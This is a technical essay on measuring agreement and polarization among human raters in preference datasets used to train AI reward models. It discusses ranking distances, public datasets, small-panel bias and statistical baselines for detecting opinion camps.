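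The problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Finding κ1 is already hard, though it becomes easy when there is no majority cycle. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that finding κ2 remains hard even then. They also give an exact method for types of rankings that can never produce a cycle. Its running time grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of raters but much more slowly with the number of responses, so it could suit a handful of raters who rank a long list.

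In practice, researchers use local search, which starts with two rankings, usually taken from the raters, and replaces one whenever this lowers the total distance, until no replacement helps. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the best pair of raters' rankings has a total distance of at most twice κ2, which limits how much is lost by considering only those rankings. Local search may miss that pair, but it did well in their tests.

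A simpler greedy method, which picks the best single ranking and then adds the best partner for it, did worse. It failed worst on a group with two large opposed camps and a few scattered raters. There it started from a compromise ranking that was close to neither camp, and its final total was 482 swaps too high. With 96 raters and 8 responses, that lowers P by about 0.36. An incomplete search can only overstate κ2, so if κ1 is exact, such errors always make a group look less polarized than it is.

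Duchin and Tapp ran a similar heuristic on ballots from 1,070 Scottish council elections and checked its answers with exact methods. The heuristic found an optimal pair of rankings in 1,010 of the elections when using swap distance.

Even a perfect search may miss the camps that matter. Consider 20 raters and four responses. Ten raters rank them A, B, C, D; eight rank them B, A, D, C; and two rank them D, C, B, A. The two outliers disagree with the largest group on all six pairs, while the eight disagree with it on only two. With one ranking, κ1 = 28. Adding a second that matches the two outliers would lower the total to 16, but adding one that matches the eight lowers it to 8, so κ2 = 8 and P = 0.333. The two best rankings are therefore those of the two larger groups, and the outliers get their own ranking only when k reaches 3.

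Duchin and Tapp prove a condition under which this can't happen. Suppose every rater's ranking is within r swaps of one of two rankings, and each camp includes at least a share s of the raters. If the two rankings are more than (4 + 2/s) × r swaps apart, every optimal solution recovers exactly those camps. The guarantee requires a distance of more than 8r swaps when the camps are equal, and more than 24r when the smaller camp has 10% of the raters.

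This condition is hard to meet for short lists. Two rankings of nine responses can differ by at most 36 swaps, so the guarantee covers equal camps only if all members are within 4 swaps of their camp's ranking. If one camp has only 10% of the raters, everyone must be within 1 swap. Two rankings of four responses can differ by at most 6 swaps, so the guarantee applies only when all members of each camp give the same ranking. The method often works well even when the condition isn't met. In simulations with 300 ballots scattered around one ranking and 700 around its reverse, it reliably found both rankings.

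### Yes-or-no ratings

Many systems collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each response instead of a ranking. For such data, Faliszewski and colleagues keep the general idea of their polarization index, which is to divide the raters into the best two groups and see how much agreement rises. Among several possible measures of agreement, they favor the average correlation between two raters' lists of answers, which doesn't rise just because most raters reject most responses.

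This choice treats unequal camps more generously than P does. With two camps that give opposite answers to everything, the correlation is 1 within a camp and −1 between camps. If the smaller camp has a share q of the raters, the overall average is (1 − 2q)². Dividing the raters by camp raises it to 1, so polarization is

1 − (1 − 2q)² = 4q(1 − q).

A camp of one third gets 0.89, the value that Faliszewski and colleagues also found in their simulations, and a camp of 10% gets 0.36 instead of 0.2. The difference comes from squaring the gaps, whereas P builds on A, their plain average. A ranking version based on the average squared gap would also give an opposed minority 4q(1 − q).

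Their simulations, with 60 raters and 60 items, show two weaknesses. The first is that noise lowers the score sharply. Two camps of equal size that disagree on every item score 1, but the score fell to 0.17 when the researchers replaced about 60% of each rater's answers with random ones. Raters who approved items at random scored 0.05. Real camps could therefore be easy to overlook when their raters are careless or inconsistent.

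The other weakness is that the score falls as the number of camps grows. Three equal camps, each approving only its own set of items, score 0.50, and four score 0.33. The paper acknowledges that such groups could reasonably count as fully polarized and leaves an index for them to future work.

Faliszewski and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't require searching for groups: the standard deviation of the distances between raters, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a polarized group, any two people are either very close or very far apart, so the distances vary a lot. For the two six-rater groups, the measure is 1 for the opposed halves and 0.64 for the six different orders, using swap distances and including each rater's zero distance from themselves. It takes little computation, so it is a practical first check for rankings.

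With thumbs-up data, though, the standard deviation measure also picks up differences in strictness. Suppose all raters agree on which items are better, but one approves only the best item, the next approves the best two, and so on. The standard deviation measure gives this group 0.47, while the correlation index gives 0.14. The correlation index is therefore the better choice for finding conflicting values rather than differences in strictness.

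### Partial rankings

Raters may also rank their favorite few responses and leave the rest unranked. Faliszewski et al. and Duchin and Tapp both extend swap distance to this case by treating the unranked responses as tied for last. A pair of responses counts as one swap if two raters order it in opposite ways, and as half a swap if one rater orders it and the other leaves it tied. Duchin and Tapp show that the resulting distance equals the expected number of swaps when the same random order breaks the ties in both rankings, which is a good reason to use a half rather than another fraction.

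The formula for P then works as before, but missing places can make raters look less polarized than they are. Suppose half the raters rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them in reverse, so P is 1. If everyone reports only their top two, the camps still disagree on four of the six pairs. Each of the other two pairs counts as half a swap because only one camp has ordered it, so the distance between the camps falls from 6 to 5. If the search considers only the raters' own ballots, as in Faliszewski and colleagues, P falls to 0.83.

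Their experiments with 16 candidates and 192 voters support this. They combined agreement, diversity and polarization into one measure of the distance between profiles, then checked how far truncation moved each profile. As long as voters ranked at least half the candidates, most profiles moved by less than 5% of the largest distance in the data, but profiles split into opposed halves moved by as much as 30%. Truncation therefore most distorts the groups that a polarization index is supposed to find.

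### Polarization in real voting data

Strongly polarized profiles seem to be rare outside simulations. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that real elections rarely resemble a group split into two opposed halves. Faliszewski and colleagues examined a larger collection from Preflib, a public library of preference data, and found no examples close to that extreme. Their yes-or-no indices gave similar results for approval data, including participatory budgeting votes and comments on a deliberation platform. French presidential elections were relatively polarized.

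The highest P in the Preflib collection was 0.40, for a set of just 12 rankings. One contest in New South Wales, with over 51,000 voters, reached 0.33. The American Psychological Association's presidential elections, where the paper mentions some tension between academics and clinicians, ranged from 0.16 to 0.30.

These voters may be deeply divided despite the low values. P comes close to 1 only if two camps of nearly equal size rank the candidates in almost opposite orders, and even bitter opponents usually agree that some candidates are hopeless. A camp of 30% that disagrees with everyone else on half the pairs produces a P of 0.3, which is about as high as P gets in any of the large elections in the collection.

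A moderate P doesn't prove that there are camps, either. The collection includes eight sets of rankings in which crowd workers ordered four items in simple puzzle tasks. Their P ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, much the same as in the psychologists' elections, although disagreement about a puzzle is more likely to reflect mistakes than opposing values. Random rankings of four items would have an even higher P, about 0.39 or more in a large group.

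## Which kinds of feedback data can support these indices?

Choices between only two responses can't show whether raters form camps, however many raters there are, because κ2 is always 0 and P equals 1 − A. If ten raters split six to four, P is 0.8 whether they belong to two hostile camps, have mild preferences that vary by degree, or chose carelessly. Distinguishing camps from a spread of tastes requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a record of each rater's choices.

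### Why P needs linked comparisons

A needs only vote counts, so a developer could estimate it even with different raters for every pair of responses. P differed between the two earlier groups of six raters, despite their identical vote counts, because the groups differ in whether the raters who put X above Y also tend to put Y above Z. Estimating P therefore requires linked comparisons, meaning several from the same identifiable rater.

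*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a related limit on estimating how much the score gap between two responses varies from person to person. With anonymous comparisons, no estimator from a broad class that covers most practical learning methods can recover this variance, even from unlimited data. Two labels from each person are enough to recover it.

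To see why, suppose every rater compares X and Y twice, independently. Let J1 be the share who pick X both times, and J2 the share who pick X first and Y second. Then J1 + J2 is the overall share of votes for X, and

J1 − (J1 + J2)²

is the variance in the raters' individual chances of picking X. Take the six-to-four vote for a cautious response over an encouraging one. If every rater picks the cautious response six times in ten, J1 is 0.36, J2 is 0.24 and the variance is 0. If six raters always pick it and four never do, J1 is 0.6, J2 is 0 and the variance is 0.24. Shirali and colleagues avoid asking anyone the same question twice by training a model on pairs of labels from the same person, often on different prompts. The model predicts how likely one person is to make any two given choices, so the estimate is only as good as those predictions.

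Two linked comparisons per rater are also enough to estimate one of the simpler measures of polarization, the standard deviation of the distances between raters. It depends only on the vote shares and on how often a choice on one pair of responses occurs with a choice on another. A developer could therefore estimate it from raters who each judged two of the six pairs among four responses, as long as enough raters judged each combination of two pairs. There is no obvious way to estimate P from such data, because matching a rater to the nearest central ranking requires the rater's whole ranking.

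### One pair of responses

With one rater per prompt, agreement (A) is always 1 and polarization (P) is always 0, because there is nobody to disagree with. This is true even when the dataset records who gave each rating. PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored the answers of 21 language models, keeps each person's ratings separate. But *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) points out that each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rated the same item.

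A is meaningful when several raters judge the same pair. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has four labels for each comparison, two from crowd workers and two from screened experts. It also lets raters call the responses tied, so anyone computing A has to decide how to count ties. Suppose one of the four raters prefers X and the other three call it a tie. If the ties are left out, A is 1. If each tie counts as half a vote for either side, A is 0.25. The extension by Faliszewski and colleagues, which uses the share of ties when that is larger than the gap, gives 0.75. That value makes more sense if the three raters agreed that the responses were equally good than if they couldn't tell which was better.

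Small panels raise another problem when their members split. Jha compared the majority view of MultiPref's crowd workers with that of its experts. The two experts disagreed on about half the comparisons, so the "majority" often depended on a convention for settling splits. Depending on the convention, the two pools chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. Computing A directly from all four votes avoids this problem.

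### A distance for ties and missing pairs

The half-swap rule from the previous section extends swap distance to rankings with ties anywhere. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, an OpenAI study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt. Each person saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. The individual rankings are public on Hugging Face.

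One prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A weighs the considerations, B defends personal freedom, C appeals to culinary tradition, and D argues that people should stop. One rater ranked them A = B > C = D, and another ranked them B > C = D > A.

| Pair | First rater | Second rater | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | tied | B first | ½ |
| A and C | A first | C first | 1 |
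| A and D | A first | D first | 1 |
| B and C | B first | B first | 0 |
| B and D | B first | B first | 0 |
| C and D | tied | tied | 0 |

The distance is 2.5. A penalty below one half would make it shorter to go from "A first" to "B first" through a tie than directly. With a penalty of 0.2, the route through a tie would have length 0.4, while the direct route has length 1. Duchin and Tapp cite a proof that any penalty from one half to one avoids such shortcuts.

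Ties also change the result for two responses. A rater who calls them equal is half a swap from either central ranking, so κ2 is half the number of ties instead of 0. If A counts each tie as half a vote for each side, 1 − A equals P plus the share of ties.

Applying the rule to missing comparisons requires a stronger assumption. The rule records a tie both when a rater declares C and D equal and when a rater never compared them, although only the first rater has expressed a view. If neither of two raters compared C and D, the pair adds nothing to the distance between the raters, as if they would have agreed.

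### Best of four

Many pairs are missing when raters pick only their favorite response. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected such choices for Community Alignment, a Meta dataset with 3,603 raters in five countries. Each rater picked the best of four responses, and 2,582 of the prompts have at least ten raters. Each choice gives the rater's preference for the three pairs that include the favorite, but not for the three pairs among the other responses.

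Under the half-swap rule, two raters with the same favorite are at distance 0. Two raters with different favorites are at distance 3, which counts one swap for the pair of favorites and half a swap for each of the four pairs that only one of the raters settled. Someone who picked A is therefore as far from those who picked B as from those who picked C. Linking the comparisons adds no information, because the vote shares of the four responses already contain everything known about the group.

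P can even give the opposite result depending on which rankings can serve as central rankings. In their work on incomplete rankings, Faliszewski and colleagues choose them from the raters' own ballots, while the original definition allows any complete ranking.

| Raters' favorites | P with ballots as centers | P with complete rankings as centers |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| A quarter for each response | 0.25 | 0.33 |

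When ballots are the centers, P is the share of raters who picked the second most popular response. With complete rankings, the evenly scattered group looks more polarized than the group with two camps. A single ranking that starts with A and then B contradicts the second camp on only one pair, so adding another ranking gains little.

A also works poorly on the same data. If a shared gap in the data counts as agreement, A is 0.5 for both groups. If it doesn't, A is 0.33 for the two halves and 0 for the quarters, but only 0.5 even for a unanimous group.

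The indices for yes-or-no ratings fit better, since picking a favorite means approving one response and rejecting three. The correlation-based polarization index that Faliszewski and colleagues favor is 0.67 when votes split evenly between two responses and 0.33 when they split evenly among four, which is at least the expected order. But the index only summarizes four vote shares, and reporting the shares themselves would be clearer.

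### Scores turned into rankings

In some datasets, raters score each response instead of choosing between responses. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, three to five raters gave each of two responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, turn these scores into preferences by subtracting one response's score from the other's. They call a difference of 1 a slight preference and a larger difference a significant one.

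Using only the order of a rater's scores removes differences in strictness, so a harsh rater who gives 2 and 3 has the same ranking as a generous one who gives 4 and 5. It also loses information. Scores of 1 and 5 count the same as 4 and 5, and a rater who gives both responses a 4 counts as indifferent even if they would have chosen one when pressed. With more responses, a five-point scale would produce many such ties. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so it supports A but can't show whether there are camps.

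Data cleaning can also distort A. HelpSteer2's original release of about 10,000 pairs combined the raters' scores and left out examples with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and their coauthors have since released the individual annotations for about 12,000 pairs, including the omitted examples. Calculating A only on the pairs that passed the filter would overstate the raters' agreement.

### Full rankings by several raters

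Full rankings support both indices. Fourteen people ranked the responses to the beef question by personal preference.

| Ranking | Raters |
|---|---|
| A > B > C > D | 4 |
| B > A > C > D | 4 |
| A > B > C = D | 2 |
| A = B > C = D | 1 |
| A > C > D > B | 1 |
| C > B > A > D | 1 |
| B > C = D > A | 1 |

Seven raters put A above B, six put B above A, and one called them equal, so the gap on that pair is 1/14. The gaps on the other five pairs are 10/14 or 12/14. Averaging all six gaps gives the index A = 55/84, or 0.655. Leaving out ties would raise the index to 0.703.

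The best single ranking is A, B, C, D, with κ1 = 14.5. The best two are A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D, with κ2 = 8.5. Then

P = 2 × (14.5 − 8.5)/(14 × 6) = 0.143.

The central rankings explain this number better than P alone does. They differ only in whether A or B comes first, so the two groups agree that A and B should both beat C and D. Adding a second reward model could match at most 7 percentage points more of these judgments than the best single model, counting a tie as half a match. The disagreement left within the groups, 2κ2/(nM), is 0.202, which is larger than P.

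The wording of the question also affects how people rank responses. The same people ranked the responses by which would be best for the world. Seven of the 14 used a tie in that ranking, compared with four in their personal ranking. One rater's two rankings differ on five of the six pairs. A and P therefore describe answers to a particular question, and a developer should decide which question's answers the reward model is meant to learn before computing either.

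### What the public datasets contain

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, also had multiple people rank several replies. It merged their rankings with Tideman's ranked pairs, a voting method that goes through the pairwise majorities from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The released data gives each reply its merged rank. A narrow majority and a unanimous one can produce the same merged ranking, so neither index can be recovered from the merged ranks.

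Hitzig and colleagues also merge rankings by averaging each response's position, which gives the Borda order. But the individual rankings are public too, so other researchers can still compute the indices.

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Raters per item | What the release keeps about raters | Usable index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | Individual labels, marked crowd or expert | A |
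| HelpSteer2 | 2, with scores | 3 to 5 | Individual labels, in the later release | A |
| PRISM | 4 in the first turn, then 2, with scores | 1 | Each participant's ratings | Neither |
| Community Alignment | 4, best one chosen | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Each rater's choices | Vote shares |
| OpenAssistant | Varies | Several | Merged ranks only | Neither |
| CoVal | 4, full ranking with ties | About 17 on average | Each rater's rankings, with an identifier | A and P |

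In Community Alignment, only the opening prompts that the researchers supplied can have many raters. From the second turn on, the raters wrote their own prompts, so their conversations diverged.

### One prompt or a whole dataset

Swap distance compares rankings of the same responses, so each prompt has its own profile and its own values of A and P. A reward model covers thousands of prompts, but averaging A over them causes little difficulty. On each prompt without a majority cycle, a reward model can match at most a share (1 + A)/2 of the judgments. The model can follow a different majority on each prompt, so the average of these limits, weighted by the number of judgments, is a limit for the whole dataset.

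Averaging P across prompts can mislead because the camps may consist of different people on each prompt. For example, 20 raters might each rank four responses to each of two prompts. If ten rank them A, B, C, D and ten rank them in reverse on both prompts, P is 1 for both. If the raters split into the same two groups on both prompts, two reward models can match every judgment.

Now suppose that each camp on the first prompt splits evenly on the second, giving four types of rater with five people in each. Two reward models can match only three quarters of the judgments, compared with half for one model, so P for the two prompts together is 0.5. With 100 such prompts and unrelated camps, the joint P would fall to about 0.08 in a very large group, although P would still be 1 on each prompt. A high average P thus shows that prompts divide people, but not that the population contains two stable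 camps that two reward models could serve.

Finding stable camps requires having the same people rank many of the same prompts. CoVal keeps rater identifiers, but its raters have too few prompts in common. If the study had assigned its 986 usable prompts at random, two people who each ranked 20 of them would share 0.4 prompts on average, and about two thirds of such pairs would share none. With the same number of rankings, roughly 16,000, 160 people could have ranked the same 100 prompts. That design would have been much more useful for finding stable camps, but would have covered fewer people and subjects.

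If researchers label the responses, they can also compare people who judged different ones. Zhang, Milli and their coauthors did this in a separate survey of 15,000 people, who each saw 20 of 60 prompts. For many prompts, they had prepared responses that leaned toward one of two opposing values, such as secular or traditional, and a balanced response. They coded each choice as 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged the codes for each person. These averages place everyone on a common scale, where a gap between two clusters would be visible. But researchers have to choose the scale in advance, and they would miss camps that divide over something else, such as the length of answers.

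### Has anyone used P on feedback data?

No published study appears to have computed P for human feedback on language models. The published values come from elections, surveys and similar collections of rankings, and the value of 0.143 for the beef question is a worked calculation for one prompt. Researchers have mostly measured disagreement in feedback data by counting how often raters pick opposite winners. One likely reason for the lack of studies using P is that suitable data is new and scarce. Most multi-rater datasets offer two responses per prompt, for which P would add nothing to A. The CoVal rankings, with about 17 raters per prompt, could support a first study of individual prompts.

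## How many raters does a trustworthy index need?

CoVal has about 17 raters per prompt, and most other multi-rater datasets have between three and five. Panels this small distort both indices.

Suppose raters have no preference between two responses and choose by tossing a coin. A very large group would split evenly, so the true gap is 0. But three raters are unanimous a quarter of the time, which makes the gap 1, and otherwise split two to one, which makes it 1/3. The average gap is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.5. With more prompts, A still settles at 0.5, because every pair of responses has the same expected gap.

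| Raters on the panel | Average A, true split 50–50 | Average A, true split 60–40 | Average A, true split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.375 | 0.405 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.603 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.20 | 0.600 |
| True value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The bias is worst for close votes, where an accurate measure matters most. With three raters, A is almost the same for an even split as for a 60–40 split. The bias also inflates the apparent limit on a reward model's accuracy, (1 + A)/2. If three raters toss coins, this formula gives a limit of 75%, although no model could correctly predict new tosses more than half the time.

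Average pairwise tau does not have this problem. Two raters who toss coins agree on half the pairs on average, so their expected tau is 0, and averaging over more pairs of raters leaves it at 0. For example, when three such raters judge one pair of responses, they are unanimous with probability 1/4, which gives a tau of 1, and split two to one with probability 3/4, which gives −1/3, so the expected value is 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. The value from a single small panel is still noisy, but the noise averages out over many prompts. No correction can make A exactly unbiased, because the expected value of any statistic computed from n votes is a polynomial in the true share, and the true gap has a sharp corner at 50% that no polynomial can match. Average pairwise tau is therefore safer to report for panels of three to five raters.

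### What chance does to polarization

With two raters, each can have their own central ranking, so κ2 is 0 and P equals 1 − A, which means all their disagreement counts as polarization. Two random rankings differ on half the pairs on average, so P averages 0.5 however many responses there are.

When three raters rank three responses at random, we can list every case. If we fix the first rater's ranking, the other two can each give any of six, which makes 36 equally likely cases. The best two central rankings always put the two closest raters together, so κ2 is the smallest distance between any two raters.

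| The three rankings | Cases | κ1 | κ2 | κ1 − κ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two the same, the third 1 swap away | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two the same, the third 2 swaps away | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two the same, the third 3 swaps away | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All different, at distances 1, 1 and 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All different, at distances 1, 2 and 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All different, at distances 2, 2 and 2 (a majority cycle) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

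Multiplying the last column by the number of cases and adding the products gives 61, so the average P is 2 × 61/(36 × 9), or 0.377. The same calculation for four responses has 576 cases and gives an average P of 0.334.

| Raters ranking at random | Average P, three responses | Average P, four responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.377 | 0.334 |
| Very many, spread evenly | 0.556 | 0.389 |

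The value for very large groups keeps falling as responses are added, and Faliszewski and colleagues report 0.13 for twenty responses. The chance baseline depends on both the number of raters and the number of responses, and it sometimes rises and sometimes falls as raters are added. A developer therefore can't correct P by subtracting a fixed amount, or compare P from a panel of three with P from a panel of 17.

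### A test against a single consensus

A fair baseline for most real panels comes from simulated raters who all belong to one group and agree about as much as the real ones. Random rankings are the wrong comparison because real raters usually agree about a good deal. The 14 raters who ranked responses to the beef question had a P of 0.143, far below 0.389, but their A was 0.655, so they had little disagreement of any kind.

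Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, give a general method for such comparisons. The analyst fits a model of data without clusters to the real data, simulates many datasets from it, and checks how often the simulated index is at least as high as the real one. They point out that resampling the real data can't provide this baseline, because the resampled data would contain any clusters present in the original.

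For rankings, the usual model without clusters is the Mallows model. It has one central ranking and a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. Each swap away from the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by φ:

probability of a ranking = φ^d / Z,

where d is its swap distance from the central ranking and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For m responses, Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)…(1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)). When φ is 0, everyone gives the central ranking. When φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

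The first step is to fit the model. The most likely central ranking is the Kemeny ranking, and the most likely φ makes the expected swap distance equal the raters' average distance, κ1/n. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give the formula for the expected distance when φ is below 1:

mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i), with i running from 1 to m.

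A computer can find φ by trying values until the two distances match. For the beef question, κ1/n = 14.5/14, or 1.04 swaps, which gives a φ of about 0.32. Under this model, 37% of raters give the central ranking A, B, C, D, and about 12% give each of the three rankings one swap away.

The second step is to simulate panels of the same size. Start with A and insert the other responses one at a time, in their central order. Each new response is most likely to go at the bottom, and each place further up is φ times as likely as the place below it. Fourteen rankings made this way make one simulated panel. If the real raters used ties, the simulation should add ties at a similar rate.

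The third step is to compute P for each simulated panel, with the same search method as for the real one, and compare. Hennig and Lin's p-value is

(1 + number of simulated panels with P at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of simulated panels).

For the beef question, the second central ranking lowered the total distance by 6, because it gave raters who preferred B to A their own ranking. In the fitted model, each rater reverses a given pair of neighboring responses with probability φ/(1 + φ), or 0.24, so the chance that at least six of 14 raters reverse A and B is about 10%. The same could happen with B and C or with C and D. By this rough calculation, which ignores ties, a little over 25% of panels with no camps would have a P of 0.143 or higher, so the beef question's P of 0.143 is no evidence of camps.

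φ has to be fitted separately for each number of responses. Boehmer and colleagues warn that, for a fixed φ, simulated rankings grow more alike as responses are added. With φ at 0.5, for example, the average rater disagrees with the central ranking on 27% of pairs when there are four responses, 19% when there are eight and 9% when there are twenty.

### How uncertain is one panel's value?

A developer can estimate how much P would vary with a different panel by resampling raters. The developer draws 14 raters at random from the panel of 14, allowing repeats, recomputes P, and does this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate interval. Each draw must take whole raters rather than single comparisons, since P depends on which judgments come from the same rater. *MSmix* (2024), which describes software for fitting a relative of the Mallows model, uses the same technique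 because the standard formulas for intervals need large samples. It also warns that keeping each rater in the group first assigned to them usually makes the intervals too narrow, so the developer should search for the two central rankings from scratch in each resample. Resampling measures only the variation between panels, so the developer still needs simulation to find the chance baseline.

Small panels can also miss a camp altogether. If a camp makes up 10% of the population, 17 randomly chosen raters will include none of its members 17% of the time. They will include at least two only about half the time, and a single member is hard to tell from a careless rater. With 40 raters, the chance of including at least two is 92%.

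Research on a related problem also points to dozens of raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines the best trade-off between raters and items for reliable statistical tests. When the analysis accounted for how raters behave across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a conversational safety dataset, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset. These figures don't carry over directly to P, but three to five raters look very few by comparison.

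### Pooling many prompts

Few developers can pay for 40 rankings of every prompt. The alternative is to test whether there is more polarization than expected across all prompts, instead of judging each one. The pooled excess is the difference between a prompt's real P and its average simulated P, averaged over all prompts. CoVal has 986 usable prompts, so prompt-level noise would shrink by a factor of about 31 if the prompts were independent. They aren't quite independent, because the same people rank several of them, so the confidence interval should come from resampling people along with all their rankings.

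Looking for individual prompts with low p-values is riskier, because about 49 of the 986 would have a p-value below 0.05 even if no prompt had camps and the test worked perfectly.

Pooling also magnifies any flaw in the baseline, and the fitting step introduces one because it chooses the Kemeny ranking to be as close as possible to the panel. Raters who rank three responses at random are on average 1.5 swaps from any fixed ranking, but in the 36 cases above, three such raters are on average only 0.77 swaps from their own Kemeny ranking. A Mallows model with that average distance has a φ of about 0.41, although the true value is 1. Raters simulated from that model would agree too much and have the wrong P. Before trusting a pooled excess, a developer should run the whole procedure on simulated panels that have no camps and check that the excess is near 0. The developer can also add camps,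 for example by giving some simulated raters the reverse central ranking, to see how large a camp has to be before the test detects it.

### What the test cannot exclude

A low p-value means the panel doesn't look like one Mallows group. Hennig and Lin stress that rejecting a simple model isn't evidence of clusters if the data have other structure the model leaves out. Three kinds of such structure seem likely in feedback data.

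Some raters take more care than others. Suppose half of a large group rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D and the other half rank them at random. P is at least 0.19, but a Mallows model with the same average distance gives about 0.10. The test would reject the model, although nobody in the group holds an opposing view. The baseline could allow for this by including the reliability parameter β that Liu and colleagues describe. But they note that a rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others, which a single β per rater doesn't capture.

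Some pairs of responses are closer than others, but the Mallows model treats every pair of neighbors in the central ranking as equally easy to reverse. The raters of the beef question were almost evenly split on A and B but mostly agreed on the other pairs. If raters split evenly on one pair among four responses and agree unanimously on the rest, P is 0.167, even though most people wouldn't say the raters had formed camps. The Plackett–Luce model is a better baseline here because it gives each response its own score. It extends the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings, so it also tests the assumption behind reward models.

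Finally, tastes may form a gradual spectrum. The even chain of rankings described earlier has a P of about 0.25 and no gap in the middle, and a large enough panel would fail the test.

Developers can check the fit without using P. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) computes how central each ranking is within a distribution and compares these values between samples, without assuming any particular ranking model. Developers can also fit several Mallows groups at once. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) suggests choosing the number of groups after which adding another does little to reduce distances within groups. Neither method shows whether raters would give the same rankings on another day.

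### Unstable answers

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters' rankings often don't record what they prefer, contrary to what we have assumed so far. It draws on survey research from the 1960s in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such answers, called non-attitudes, come from people who have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

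Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories: non-attitudes; constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind; measurement artifacts, which include mistakes such as misreading the task; and genuine preferences. Only genuine preferences give a strong signal about what people value. The researchers accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad response, reflect stable preferences.

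Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, where some people happened to score the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk, but none involving opinions, values or creative tasks. These labels depend on the researchers' view of which preferences are plausible. The counts also don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent.

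The paper's broader estimate is that the same person scored the two responses at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of similar responses in PRISM (19.9%). But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses, so some of the score differences may reflect real differences between responses.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are. It included three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request with different technical wording. This is good evidence that wording affects ratings, though it rests on three pairs and one researcher's judgment that they were equivalent.

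### The inconsistency ratio

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues use an indirect measure for each rater. They sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and compute

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from all the rater's scores.

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. Most raters averaged below 1. Those with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above the median, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The paper concludes that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, rather than just adding random noise.

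However, the ratio may not measure stability well. Suppose a rater scores four privacy prompts 10, 15, 85 and 90 because two are harmless and two are serious. Their ratio could be high even if they gave the same scores a week later. Someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80 has a ratio of 0. The link with leniency may therefore arise partly because strict raters give high scores to every prompt in a theme, while lenient raters give them only to the worst prompts.

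The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix describes a simulation with panels of five, in which 17 verdicts flipped when the panels came only from raters with low ratios, and 11 flipped when they came only from raters with high ratios. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The 18.6% figure is close to 28 out of 150, the sum of the two counts, so it seems to overstate the effect of filtering. The paper also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen halves of the raters, which would flip some close verdicts too.

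### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions measure stability directly. As explained earlier, two independent answers from each rater reveal how much the raters' individual chances of preferring X to Y vary. In a large group, this variance is tied to two rates of agreement:

(agreement with oneself) − (agreement with another rater) = 2 × (variance of the raters' chances).

In the earlier six-to-four vote, two different raters agree 52% of the time. If every rater picks the cautious response six times in ten, a rater who judges the same comparison twice also gives the same answer 52% of the time. If six in ten raters always pick the cautious response and the rest never do, each rater gives the same answer 100% of the time.

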